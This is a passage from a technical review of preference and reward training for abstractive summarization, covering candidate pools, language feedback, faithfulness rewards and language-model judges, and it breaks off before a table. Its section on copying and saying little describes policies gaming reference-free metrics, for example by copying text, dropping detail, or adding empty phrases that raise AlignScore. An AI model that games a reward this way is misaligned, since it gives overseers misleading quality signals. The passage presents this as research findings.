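Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token. The randomly sampled summaries were also far less faithful, so the pairs in the last row differ very widely in quality as well as in wording. Ye and colleagues think those pairs were too easy to teach BART much, which fits with plausible errors being more useful in faithfulness training.

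The trade-off with relevance appeared here too, as ROUGE-L fell from 36.4 to 33.9. In seven of eight comparisons across four models and two datasets, a GPT model that judged overall quality preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to the new ones. It tended to favor summaries with more detail.

In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid that trade-off when choosing pairs. They also summarized hospital stays from MIMIC-III. An 8B Llama model wrote eight candidates for each prompt, and a second model checked every statement in them against the patient's records. The researchers kept a pair only if one summary was much better supported than the other and both made a similar number of checkable statements, so that a summary wouldn't be preferred just because it made fewer of them.

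They then removed the controls on length, repetition and number of statements and trained the model again. This widened the gap in support between the paired summaries, but the results got worse. According to GPT-4o, the records contradicted 8.6% of the new model's statements, compared with 7.4% with the controls and 10.2% with random pairs. Its summaries were also about five times as repetitive and contained fewer supported statements.

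Two researchers who specialize in medical text compared the main trained model's summaries with the original model's, without knowing which was which. In 100 judgments, they found the trained model's summary more faithful 56 times and the original's 18 times. They also found that the trained model's summary preserved important medical information better 47 times, and the original's 20 times.

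## Candidates from prompted GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

A rule for choosing candidates can only pick from those in the pool. Griffin Adams, who led the study of hospital records and scientific papers, also worked on improving the pool. In *Generating EDU Extracts for Plan-Guided Summary Re-Ranking*, Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) developed a way to make candidates differ in content and tried it on GPT-3.5, a large OpenAI model that they prompted with instructions and examples instead of fine-tuning.

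### Salience and uniqueness

The researchers wanted candidates for selection, in which a model writes 16 summaries and BRIO picks one. They required each candidate set to have salience and uniqueness. Salience means every candidate should cover relevant content, because a selector often misses the best one. Uniqueness means the candidates should cover different parts of the document, because there is little to gain from choosing among summaries with the same content.

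To measure both, they split each document into elementary discourse units (EDUs), which are roughly clauses, and search for the selection of clauses that overlaps most with each summary. The ROUGE-1 score of those clauses against the reference measures salience, and the number of different selections among the candidates measures uniqueness. In the ferry example, B and D both match the document's first sentence, so they count as one selection, even though D wrongly says that the ferry is closing for good. Neither measure detects such errors, and the researchers don't consider faithfulness.

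On CNN/DailyMail, ordinary decoding methods fell short on one requirement or both:

| How the model wrote 16 candidates | Distinct selections of content | ROUGE-1 of the selected clauses | ROUGE-1 of the summary BRIO chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 6.3 | 41.8 | 45.26 |
| Diverse beam search | 12.7 | 41.5 | 46.98 |
| Nucleus sampling | 9.9 | 42.0 | 46.57 |
| One summary per plan | 13.0 | 43.6 | 47.59 |

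With both kinds of beam search, the content also became less relevant further down the list of candidates, most steeply with diverse beam search.

### One summary per plan

The last row shows the researchers' remedy, which uses two models. The first, adapted from BART, writes a plan by copying clauses from the document and determines where the plan ends. Each clause must come later in the document than the previous one, so two plans can't contain the same clauses in different orders. Beam search returns 16 different plans. For each plan, the second model reads the document with the planned clauses marked and writes one summary, the top result from ordinary beam search. For the ferry story, one plan might contain the Monday stop and the free bus, and another the Monday stop and the Friday return.

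The second model learns from references. For a document $D$ with reference $R$, training maximizes

$$\lambda \log p(R \mid D, S^*) + \lambda \log\big(1 - p(R \mid D, S^-)\big) + \beta \log p(R \mid D)$$

where $S^*$ is the set of clauses that best matches the reference and $S^-$ is a random set of the same size. The first term teaches the model to write the reference when the right clauses are marked. The second teaches it not to write the reference when the wrong ones are, so that it can't ignore the marks. The third is ordinary maximum likelihood training without a plan. Dropping the second term did little harm, lowering the ROUGE-1 of the chosen summaries from 47.59 to 47.43. The model doesn't follow its plans perfectly, which is why 16 plans produced only 13.0 distinct selections.

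That is barely more than diverse beam search produced, so most of the improvement over it probably came from more relevant content. Plans helped more on the New York Times articles, where they reached a ROUGE-1 of 57.19, against 55.24 for the best ordinary method. On XSum they made no real difference (48.44 against 48.40), perhaps because the references include details that the articles don't support, and selecting clauses from an article can't supply those.

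For GPT-3.5, the researchers kept the plan model and replaced the second model with a prompt. They marked the planned clauses in 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles and asked GPT-3.5 to summarize only the marked text, with three worked examples in each prompt. The summaries BRIO selected scored 43.56 on ROUGE-1, compared with 42.51 when it selected from candidates sampled at a higher temperature and 40.84 for a single summary with no selection. So about three-fifths of the gain came from choosing among 16 candidates, and the rest from the plans. The researchers also requested three sentences for the single summary but one to three for the planned ones.

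Higher ROUGE scores don't show that readers would prefer the planned summaries. The researchers cite studies in which people preferred GPT summaries that had lower ROUGE scores than those of fine-tuned models.

Adams and colleagues released all the GPT-3.5 candidates for use in RLHF and calibration, but their own experiments used them only for selection. No later study seems to have trained on them. One obstacle is that the articles come from the CNN/DailyMail test set, so a model trained on them would need to be tested on other articles.

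A candidate set that works well for selection may also be less useful for training. When all 16 candidates are strong, a selector that picks the wrong one still returns a good summary. Training on rankings needs a clear difference between better and worse candidates, and that difference could shrink if every plan picks relevant clauses.

### Rewriting from written feedback

Plans vary what a model covers, but they don't tell it what readers missed. A person can do that in a sentence, such as "mention the free bus". Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, tested whether a model could learn from comments of this kind. They used InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and 100 Reddit posts:

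1. InstructGPT wrote a summary of each post.
2. Two of the researchers wrote feedback on it.
3. InstructGPT read the post, the summary and the feedback, and wrote 20 new versions.
4. A separate model converted the feedback and the rewrites into vectors, and the researchers kept the rewrite closest in meaning to the feedback.
5. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 rewrites they had kept, because OpenAI didn't offer fine-tuning for InstructGPT.

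In one case, the first draft covered only whether a woman should question her boyfriend about visiting a former partner. The feedback was to add that he had already denied it and had lied to her before, and the chosen rewrite included both facts. But fine-tuning on the rewrites is only imitation, and imitation worked less well in SLiC-HF than training on pairs.

On 100 new posts, the fine-tuned model's summaries beat the ones Reddit users had written 51% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points. A copy of GPT-3 fine-tuned on InstructGPT's first drafts won 44% of the time, and GPT-3 without fine-tuning won 19%. Most of the improvement over GPT-3 without fine-tuning therefore required no feedback, and the remaining 7 points could be due to chance. One of the researchers did all the judging.

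That advantage disappeared in a larger experiment. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired 31 annotators, who wrote feedback on summaries of 5,000 posts and an ideal summary of each post. With 100 posts, training on rewrites and training on first drafts both gave a win rate of 19.6%. All the win rates were lower this time because the models' summaries were compared with the annotators' summaries, which people preferred to the Reddit users' own 72% of the time. With the annotators' more varied feedback, choosing the rewrite closest in meaning to the feedback was also no better than choosing one at random, so the researchers instead asked the model whether each rewrite had dealt with the feedback.

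With all 5,000 posts, rewrites had a small lead:

| GPT-3 fine-tuned on | Win rate | Win rate in a second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 27.3% | – |
| Annotators' summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| Rewrites | 31.3% | 36.0% |

Surprisingly, the rewrites did at least as well as the annotators' summaries, even though people preferred the annotators' summaries to the first drafts 83% of the time and the rewrites only 69% of the time. The researchers suggest that GPT-3 can learn to imitate the rewrites more closely. Before any fine-tuning, its average loss was 1.37 on the rewrites and 1.61 on the annotators' summaries, so the rewrites were already closer to what it would write. The second evaluation used the same summaries and found almost no difference, so the safer conclusion is that the model-written rewrites were about as useful as the better summaries written by people.

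Ranking summaries was a better use of the annotators' time than writing feedback. Annotators took about 61 seconds to compare two summaries and 182 seconds to write feedback. When a reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons chose the best of 64 summaries from the instruction-trained model, the chosen summaries won 45.1% of the time in the second evaluation. Choosing from the summaries of the model trained on rewrites raised this to 50.8%, so models seem to learn different things from the two kinds of feedback. Both results required generating 64 summaries for every post.

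### When a larger model writes for a smaller one

In the feedback experiments, the model that wrote the rewrites was as large as the one that learned from them, but developers often want to use a large model's summaries to train a small one that is cheap to run. The large model can mention things that the small one would always leave out, but its style and mistakes also differ from the small model's. Suppose that GPT-3.5's worse summaries of the ferry story tend to be wordy, while the small model tends to get the return date wrong. Training on ranked GPT-3.5 summaries would then teach the small model to be brief but wouldn't correct its dates.

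Text from a stronger model is better only in some respects. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) had people rate human reference summaries and the output of five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on scales from 1 to 5. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, and human summaries written specially for the study had an even larger lead on both. On coherence, GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human reference summaries. A small model trained to resemble such models may therefore gain more in fluency than in accuracy.

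Evidence on training a model with candidates from another model remains mixed. In *CroCo*, a 9B model gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, from preference pairs generated by a 3B model, while pairs of the 9B model's own outputs usually helped.

Borrowed summaries did much better in a November 2026 experiment on Reddit posts. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) asked whether a fixed budget is better spent on human preference data or model-generated data. For the generated data, an 8B Llama-based model invented posts and wrote two summaries of each, and a 32B Qwen model picked the better one by majority vote over 32 judgments. This cost about 2 cents per pair. The human data were OpenAI's comparisons, which they priced at $1.30 each, based on what another project had paid its workers. The researchers fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters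 on the preferred summaries, then trained them with DPO on the pairs.

Models trained on generated pairs did better than models trained on human comparisons at every budget. With Llama 3.1 8B, the best win rate against the preferred summaries in OpenAI's test set was 72% with generated pairs and 59% with human comparisons. The lower price of generated pairs doesn't fully explain the difference. 10,000 generated pairs cost about $200, while the same number of human comparisons cost $13,000, and most of the gain from generated pairs came within the first $100. Training on 230 human comparisons lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's win rate from 41% to 20%, and the model needed about 6,000 comparisons to recover.

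The labels "human" and "synthetic" are misleading here because models from 2020 wrote most of the summaries in OpenAI's comparisons. The experiment therefore changed the writer, the ranker and the posts together, so we can't tell which change mattered. Its judge was another language model, which may have favored the newer style. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that Llama models, used as judges without further training, preferred model-written summaries to human ones. Banerjee and colleagues compared their judge with two of the researchers on 50 pairs of summaries. It agreed with one researcher 78% of the time and with the other 66%, while the two researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time.

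Another model's summaries may have worked so well because each model was first trained to imitate the preferred summaries, and so was already familiar with their style when DPO compared two summaries written in it. The gains soon leveled off, however, perhaps because there is a limit to what can be learned from a single 8B model's summaries. As the amount of generated data increased from $300 to $1,000 worth, Llama's win rate fell, and the share of its summaries that broke off mid-sentence rose from 1.6% to 8.1%.

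A larger model can also supply only the worse summary in each pair. *TrueBrief* (2026) used an 8B Llama model to put errors into reference summaries by replacing names and other entities with false ones or adding unsupported details. DPO on the resulting pairs made summaries more faithful, mainly for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. Larger models benefited less, possibly because they were already unlikely to make such errors.

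Distillation can avoid the mismatch in style and errors. A small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for each token, and in the on-policy version it trains on summaries it wrote itself. This training corrects the student's own mistakes without needing candidates from the teacher. *Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation* (2026) compared distillation methods on dialogue summarization, using 1,000 training examples. Ordinary on-policy distillation had the same win rate as supervised distillation, 54.3%, so training on the student's own summaries was not enough to give an advantage on this task. The paper's modified method reached 56.5%.

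## Training for factual consistency

Readers may prefer a summary that contains an invented fact, because accuracy is only one of the qualities they judge. In *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) compared versions of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Reddit posts. The fine-tuned model scored 89.2 out of 100 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well a document supports a summary. After training on OpenAI's human comparisons, it scored 88.1 with DPO and 83.1 with PPO.

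One remedy for unsupported statements is to rank summaries only by faithfulness (also called factual consistency). A summary that contains an unsupported statement can then serve as the worse example in a training comparison or receive a low reward. Methods differ in where they get unfaithful summaries and how they identify them.

### Contrasting references with errors

In *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang (2021) first studied the errors they wanted to remove. Annotators checked 600 summaries written by BART and PEGASUS. On XSum, 58.7% of BART's summaries and 44.0% of PEGASUS's contained at least one detail that neither the article nor Wikipedia supported.

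The models tended to give low probabilities to such details. One BART summary wrongly mentioned Manchester City, and BART gave the first token of that name a probability of 0.10. The same summary correctly added footballer Wayne Rooney's first name, which the article also lacked, and BART gave "Wayne" a probability of 0.92. Cao and Wang therefore treated a model's own summary as unfaithful if a name or number in it began with a low-probability token.

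They also made artificial errors by editing the references in three ways:

- They swapped a name for another of the same type from the article. In the ferry example, this could change "stops on Monday" to "stops on Friday".
- They deleted a name or phrase and had BART fill the gap without seeing the article.
- They cut the reference off before a name or phrase and had a summarization model finish it.

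Cao and Wang used the reference and a paraphrase of it as the good examples, making the paraphrase by translating the reference into German and back. Their contrastive loss has nearly the same form as the one Adams and colleagues later used to improve faithfulness, but the denominator also includes the similarity between the two good summaries. The scaling constant $\tau$ is 1. With two bad summaries and all similarities at 0.9, the loss is 1.10. If the similarities between good and bad summaries fall to 0, the loss drops to 0.60. Cao and Wang added this loss to the usual maximum likelihood loss with equal weight.

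The table shows scores on QuestEval, which generates questions from the article and the summary and tests whether each text answers the other's questions:

| Bad examples | BART, XSum | BART, CNN/DailyMail | PEGASUS, XSum | PEGASUS, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 33.09 | 50.94 | 32.50 | 50.21 |
| Summaries of other articles | 33.18 | 50.99 | 32.64 | 51.03 |
| Swapped names | 33.30 | 51.05 | 33.09 | 51.16 |
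| Refilled phrases | 33.35 | 51.03 | 33.06 | 51.17 |
| Regenerated endings | 33.22 | 50.96 | 33.16 | 51.16 |
| Model's own low-confidence summaries | 33.35 | 51.05 | 33.21 | 50.85 |

Cao and Wang favor the model's own errors over artificial ones, but these scores don't show a clear advantage. The model's own summaries were best or tied for best in three columns and gave the smallest improvement in the fourth.

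Human annotators compared summaries of 100 articles from each dataset with those from the ordinary fine-tuned BART. On XSum, training on the model's own errors made summaries more faithful in 31.3% of judgments and less faithful in 7.0%. With summaries of other articles as the bad examples, the figures were 21.7% and 10.3%, so realistic errors seemed to help. On CNN/DailyMail, the two versions were almost equal. The annotators didn't judge any model trained on artificial errors with this loss, so the human evaluation doesn't show whether those work better or worse than the model's own errors.

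### Rewarding summaries that the document supports

CLIFF still uses a reference as its good example, even though many XSum references are unfaithful. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, removed references from this stage of training. Their policy writes a summary $y$ of document $x$, and an entailment model with 11 billion parameters estimates the probability that the document supports it. The total reward is

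$$R(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\log P(\text{entailed} \mid x, y) - \alpha \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SL}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi^{\text{RL}}$ is the policy and $\pi^{\text{SL}}$ is the fine-tuned model. The second term is the usual KL penalty. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a summary with an entailment probability of 0.9 gets −0.09 from the first term, and one with a probability of 0.3 gets −1.08.

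The researchers trained two versions of an 11B T5 model on XSum. One had a weak KL penalty ($\alpha = 0.1$) and the other a stronger one ($\alpha = 0.2$) and a lower sampling temperature. For comparison, they used the same entailment model to remove unsupported references from the dataset, then fine-tuned T5 on the remaining 60%. Three people rated each summary of 100 articles:

| Training | Supported, per entailment model | Supported, per raters | Covers important content, per raters | ROUGE-1 | Length (tokens) |
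|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 45.3 | 21.7 |
| Fine-tuning on filtered references | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 43.8 | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, stronger penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 44.8 | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, weaker penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 41.8 | 17.7 |

The weaker penalty doubled the share of summaries that raters considered fully supported. Filtering the references raised it by only 4 points, which is within the margin of error. The same entailment model was therefore much more useful for scoring the policy's summaries than for cleaning its training data. The raters found only 23.6% of the references fully supported, so it makes sense that ROUGE fell as faithfulness improved.

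Roit and colleagues also had people rate summaries from CLIFF. The raters considered 28.3% of them fully supported, compared with 38.3% of the summaries from a T5 model with 220 million parameters trained on the entailment reward.

The gap between the second and third columns reflects errors that the reward doesn't detect and that training therefore can't remove. For the version with the weaker penalty, most raters judged the summary unsupported in 39 of the 100 cases. In 28 of these, the problem was a small added detail such as a name, number or job title. The entailment model had accepted most of them, possibly because it relied on information it had learned in training about the people involved.

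The policy's summaries often became more faithful by including less detail. The researchers examined 60 cases in which the entailment model's classification of a summary changed during training. In 27, the policy had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something vaguer, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth". In a test of model size, the 220-million-parameter policy left out much more and wrote summaries about half as long as the references.

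### Preference pairs from two decoding methods

Choi and colleagues avoided the need for a judge by assuming that beam search produces more faithful summaries than random sampling. For each document, they generated one summary with each method, using the fine-tuned model. They then trained the model with DPO, always treating the beam search summary as the better one.

The assumption is safe when the random samples are bad enough. Here, the random samples came from GPT-J at a temperature of 5, which produces near-nonsense. On Reddit posts, GPT-J's beam search summaries had an AlignScore of 89.2, compared with 24.7 for the random samples.

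Training improved AlignScore for all three models they tested on both Reddit posts and XSum, but usually not by much:

| Model | Reddit, before | Reddit, after | XSum, before | XSum, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 89.2 | 91.6 | 64.0 | 65.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.9 | 92.1 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 84.9 | 85.3 | 65.8 | 67.3 |

Reversing the pairs, so that GPT-J was trained to prefer the random samples, lowered its Reddit score only from 89.2 to 87.6. Pairs this unequal may have little influence on the model, whichever summary it is trained to prefer.

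People also compared 100 pairs of summaries, each with one from the trained GPT-J and one from the version trained with DPO on human comparisons. The researchers selected 50 pairs in which one model's summary had a much higher AlignScore and 50 in which the other's did. People preferred the summary with the higher AlignScore in 69 pairs. They preferred the trained GPT-J's summary in 51, but this doesn't estimate how often they would prefer it overall, because of how the researchers selected the pairs.

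The method failed when Choi and colleagues replaced random sampling with greedy decoding. GPT-J's AlignScore fell to 52.0 and its ROUGE-L to 0.87, so it had almost stopped writing usable summaries. The researchers suggest that the method failed because the summaries in each pair were too similar.

Ye and colleagues found evidence for a different explanation, that many of the labels were wrong. BART's beam search summaries of XSum articles had an average AlignScore of 61.9, and its greedy summaries had 58.9. Because these averages are so close, the greedy summary must often be the more faithful one. When Ye and colleagues labeled every beam search summary as better, training lowered BART's score to 36.3. When they labeled the same kind of pairs with their two faithfulness metrics, training raised it to 86.1. Similar summaries can therefore make good training pairs if the labels are based on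 a measure of faithfulness.

Choi and colleagues ran three rounds of the method, using beam search summaries from the latest model as the better examples each time. The summaries became more faithful but contained more text copied from the posts, and one third-round summary was almost identical to the post's title.

### Copying and saying little

A reference-free metric gives high scores to copied sentences and to summaries that make few claims. A policy can therefore improve its score without learning to paraphrase accurately.

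In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) tested how closely two such metrics tracked copying. They used human ratings of summaries from 16 systems on CNN/DailyMail and measured copying by density, as Adams and colleagues later did. FactCC, an entailment metric trained on artificial errors, had a correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings but 0.59 with density. DAE, which checks the grammatical relations between words, had correlations of 0.38 with the ratings and 0.76 with density.

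They then used each measure to decide which of two systems was more faithful. Density alone matched the human ranking for 81.0% of pairs, slightly better than DAE (80.4%) and FactCC (78.9%). But developers most need to compare systems that people have rated as faithful and that copy relatively little, and among these all three measures were right only 38% to 40% of the time, worse than guessing.

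To address this, Durmus and colleagues trained a new metric to judge faithfulness while making density hard to predict from the metric's internal representation of the text. The metric ranked 85.3% of all pairs correctly and 59.2% of the difficult ones.

Newer metrics have similar weaknesses. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, added empty phrases to summaries. In one extreme case, adding "The summary entails the information the document discusses" raised AlignScore from 0.33 to 0.76. Such phrases typically added 0.10 to 0.15 to the scores of several metrics, about as much as correcting a factual error did. SummaC, one of the two metrics Ye and colleagues used to label their pairs, didn't give corrected summaries higher scores.

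This weakness is probably most dangerous in reinforcement learning, where a policy can discover such phrases and repeat them. It matters less when the training pairs are a fine-tuned model's own summaries, which are unlikely to contain such phrases. It also makes the final scores less trustworthy. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, recommend using reference-free metrics to diagnose models' behavior and not to measure progress, partly because a system can search for the output that the metric scores highest.

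Cao and Wang used FactCC to choose among BART's beam search candidates for XSum. The FactCC score rose from 23.9 to 38.5, but QuestEval fell slightly and some of the chosen summaries contained peculiar words. Annotators still found the chosen summaries more faithful than the ordinary ones in 23.7% of judgments and less faithful in only 4.7%. The selection therefore did improve faithfulness, but the FactCC score exaggerated the improvement.

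Roit and colleagues anticipated the objection, so they measured copying and length and asked raters about content. Density, a measure of copying, rose only from 0.79 to 0.98 with the weaker penalty, compared with 1.21 for CLIFF. Raters found that the shorter summaries covered the important content more often, which rules out the worst kind of reward hacking for the 11B model. The summaries in each of Ye and colleagues' pairs are worded similarly, which also limits how much the better one can gain by copying.

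### Newer models and medical summaries

Large models still write unsupported statements, as *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes of models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Earlier training methods don't always help them. Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, adapted CLIFF to Llama 2 7B, using refilled phrases as the errors, and compared it with their own method. The table shows AlignScore:

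| Training | SAMSum | XSum | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 80.7 | 56.3 | 46.9 |
| CLIFF | 81.3 | 57.5 | 45.6 |
| SCOPE | 83.7 | 65.1 | 58.2 |

SCOPE fine-tunes a model on half the dataset, then uses it to write unfaithful summaries of the other half. At each step, with probability $\alpha$, the next token comes from the pretrained model, which can't see the document. For example, the fine-tuned model might write "The Harwick ferry will stop running on" and the pretrained model might add "Tuesday". DPO then trains the fine-tuned model to prefer the reference to the unfaithful summary.

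The best values of $\alpha$ were between 0.4 and 0.6. With much less interference, the probabilities of both summaries fell during training and the model began to repeat itself. With much more, the errors were so obvious that the model learned little.

SCOPE always prefers the reference, but its ROUGE-L on XSum fell from 34.9 to 27.6. The model seems to have learned more from the errors than from the references. *TrueBrief* warns that training of this kind can also teach a model the style of the preferred summaries instead of their faithfulness. GPT-4 judged SCOPE's XSum summaries more faithful than the fine-tuned model's 61% of the time and less faithful 36% of the time. People evaluated only SCOPE's descriptions of data tables, and preferred them in 40% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 15%.

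Gains are much smaller for models that haven't been fine-tuned on unreliable references. On XSum, the method of Ye and colleagues raised AlignScore by 24.7 points for BART and 16.1 for GPT-J, both fine-tuned on XSum references. It added only 2.6 points for Llama 3.2 and 0.7 for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These two models had received only instructions, and their scores started above 82. Much of the improvement in older experiments may therefore have come from undoing the effects of bad references.

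Medical summaries leave more room for improvement, and research on them has more directly addressed summaries that say too little. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) used GRPO with a reward for both supported claims and completeness, so leaving out important facts lowers the score. The method needed no references or separate reward model. Training improved both measures on two benchmarks, and a separate evaluation by GPT-5 found fewer omissions and unsupported statements. *ASCRIBE* (2026) adapted these two rewards for Thai clinical notes and added three more, for individual facts, clinical significance and format.

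In their work on hospital summaries, Liu and colleagues built a similar balance into the choice of preference pairs. Their verifier labels each statement as supported, contradicted or not addressed. If there are $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_C$ of these and $n$ statements in all, the score is

$$U = n_A - 3n_B - 0.5n_C + 0.25\min(n, 12)$$

minus penalties for repetition and for comments about the task. A summary with ten supported statements and two contradicted ones scores 7, while one with only four statements, all supported, scores 5. The two could not form a training pair in any case, because paired summaries may differ by at most six statements.

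The verifier was unreliable on single statements. Even when it was relatively confident that the records contradicted a statement, it was right only about 29% of the time. But the two summaries in a pair differed greatly, with an average of 0.5 statements labeled as contradicted in the better one and 4.8 in the worse one.

After DPO on 1,513 pairs, the share of statements that GPT-4o judged to be contradicted fell from 11.6% to 6.4%, and the number of supported statements per summary rose from 12.0 to 14.6. Fine-tuning on only the better summaries lowered the contradicted share to just 10.0%. This is better evidence than Roit and colleagues had that a model can become more faithful without saying less.

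The improvement was much smaller on new data. For 1,000 patients from a later version of the same hospital database, the share of contradicted statements fell from 11.2% to 10.2%, and the number of statements barely changed. GPT-4o found at least one contradicted statement in 54.4% of the trained model's summaries, compared with 58.5% before training.

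## Language models as judges of summary candidates

A model that checks single statements, like the verifier for hospital summaries, assesses only part of what makes a summary good. A general-purpose language model, given only a prompt, can instead choose which of two summaries is better overall. This method needs no reference summaries or new human labels, but any bias in the judge can enter the training data.

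### From a prompt to a reward

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) uses instruction-tuned PaLM 2 models with no special training as judges. The prompt contains instructions, a Reddit post and two numbered summaries. The researchers take the probabilities the model assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescale them to add up to 1.

In the version that agreed best with people, the model first writes an explanation covering coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The researchers add this explanation to the prompt before reading the probabilities. They repeat both steps with the summaries in the opposite order and average the two results.

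Suppose the judge prefers ferry summary A to B with probability 0.8 when A comes first and 0.5 when A comes second. The label is then $q = 0.65$, and the reward model's loss on this pair is

$$L = -q \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-q)\log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reward model's scores. With $q = 1$, this is OpenAI's reward model loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens. With $q = 0.65$, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.62, so an uncertain judgment teaches the reward model only a small difference.

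Lee and colleagues also tried a version without a reward model. During reinforcement learning, the judge rates each new summary from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the judge gives 6, 7 and 8 probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 7.1 before rescaling. This version has no reward model that can go out of date, but the judge has to rate every summary the policy generates.

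### AI and human labels for the same summaries

To compare AI labels with human ones, Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on OpenAI's human comparisons and another on PaLM 2-L's labels for the same pairs. They therefore changed the ranker without changing the writer, unlike the experiments on online DPO and on generated preference data. The policies were PaLM 2-XS models. People then ranked the finished summaries:

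| Comparison | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L labels against fine-tuned model | 71% | 59% |
| Human labels against fine-tuned model | 73% | 61% |
| PaLM 2-L labels against human labels | 50% | 47% |
| PaLM 2-XS labels against fine-tuned model | 68% | 59% |
| PaLM 2-XS direct ratings against fine-tuned model | 74% | 65% |

AI labels worked about as well as human labels, and the researchers estimate that AI labeling costs less than a tenth as much. A reward model trained on both kinds of label did no better than one trained on human labels alone.

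The PaLM 2-XS result is surprising because that model was a poor judge. On pairs where the human labelers were confident, it agreed with them only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2-L. The reward model trained on its labels was also less accurate, at 66.4% versus 74.2%. One possible explanation for the result is that random labeling mistakes, unlike consistent ones, partly cancel out over tens of thousands of pairs, so a judge's agreement rate alone doesn't fully predict how useful its labels will be.

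Human and AI labels may also lead to different faults. Lee and colleagues noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, while the one trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. However, a blind comparison on 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

### BRIO with rankings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

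In *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2023), including several of BRIO's researchers, replaced BRIO's ROUGE rankings with rankings from language models. They first fine-tuned BART on about 10,000 GPT-3.5 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. BART then wrote 32 candidates for each of up to about 1,000 articles, and the researchers kept a varied set of eight per article. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 received all eight in one prompt, wrote an explanation and ranked them.

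The method combined BRIO's contrastive loss with maximum likelihood training on a summary written by the language model, so this stage needed no human-written references.

Judges disagreed about whether two models, one trained on GPT-3.5's rankings and the other on GPT-4's, wrote better summaries than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 preferred both models' summaries to its own. GPT-4 preferred GPT-3.5's summaries to those of the model trained on GPT-4's rankings. Crowd workers agreed with GPT-4, choosing GPT-3.5's summary for 61 of 100 articles and the trained model's for 39.

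The researchers also compared summaries of 50 articles themselves. The table shows how many times each system won or tied on overall quality:

| System 1 | System 2 | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | BART fine-tuned on the original references | 49 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | BART fine-tuned on GPT-4 summaries | 35 | 18 |
| BART fine-tuned on GPT-4 summaries | BART trained on GPT-4 rankings | 17 | 39 |
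| GPT-3.5 | BART trained on rankings by similarity to Llama 2 summaries | 28 | 25 |

The third row is good evidence for training on rankings, because GPT-4 supplied the training signal for both systems and its rankings of BART's own candidates helped more than its summaries did. In the last row, the researchers slightly preferred GPT-3.5, while GPT-4's evaluation had favored the BART model.

No judge was very reliable on such close comparisons. The researchers agreed with one another only 55% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4's agreement with the researchers' majority verdict on overall quality was 0.105. A single crowd worker scored 0.062, a majority of crowd workers scored 0.166, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.018.

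Liu and colleagues also ranked candidates by their average log probability per token under a version of GPT-3. Training on just 100 articles raised the average for BART's summaries to −0.318. The average was −0.420 for a BART model that had only imitated GPT-3's summaries, and −0.271 for GPT-3's own summaries. But this score's agreement with the researchers' judgments was −0.029, so BART had quickly improved on a measure that barely predicted which of two close summaries people preferred.

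### More detailed feedback

Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, tested how the judge's instructions affect training. They collected 14,000 documents, including news, medical papers, interviews and meetings, and had 13 models summarize them. Ten were large language models, and the other three were older models such as BART. A Llama 3 model then scored the summaries in one of four ways:

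- The 8B version gave each summary one overall rating from 1 to 5.
- The 70B version gave one overall rating.
- The 70B version rated faithfulness, completeness and conciseness separately.
- The 70B version checked each sentence against the document and each key fact against the summary, which gave a percentage for each of the three qualities.

The researchers turned each set of scores into 92,000 preference pairs and trained the 8B model on them with DPO. Quality in the table is the average of the three percentages, first as measured by a Llama 3 judge and then by people:

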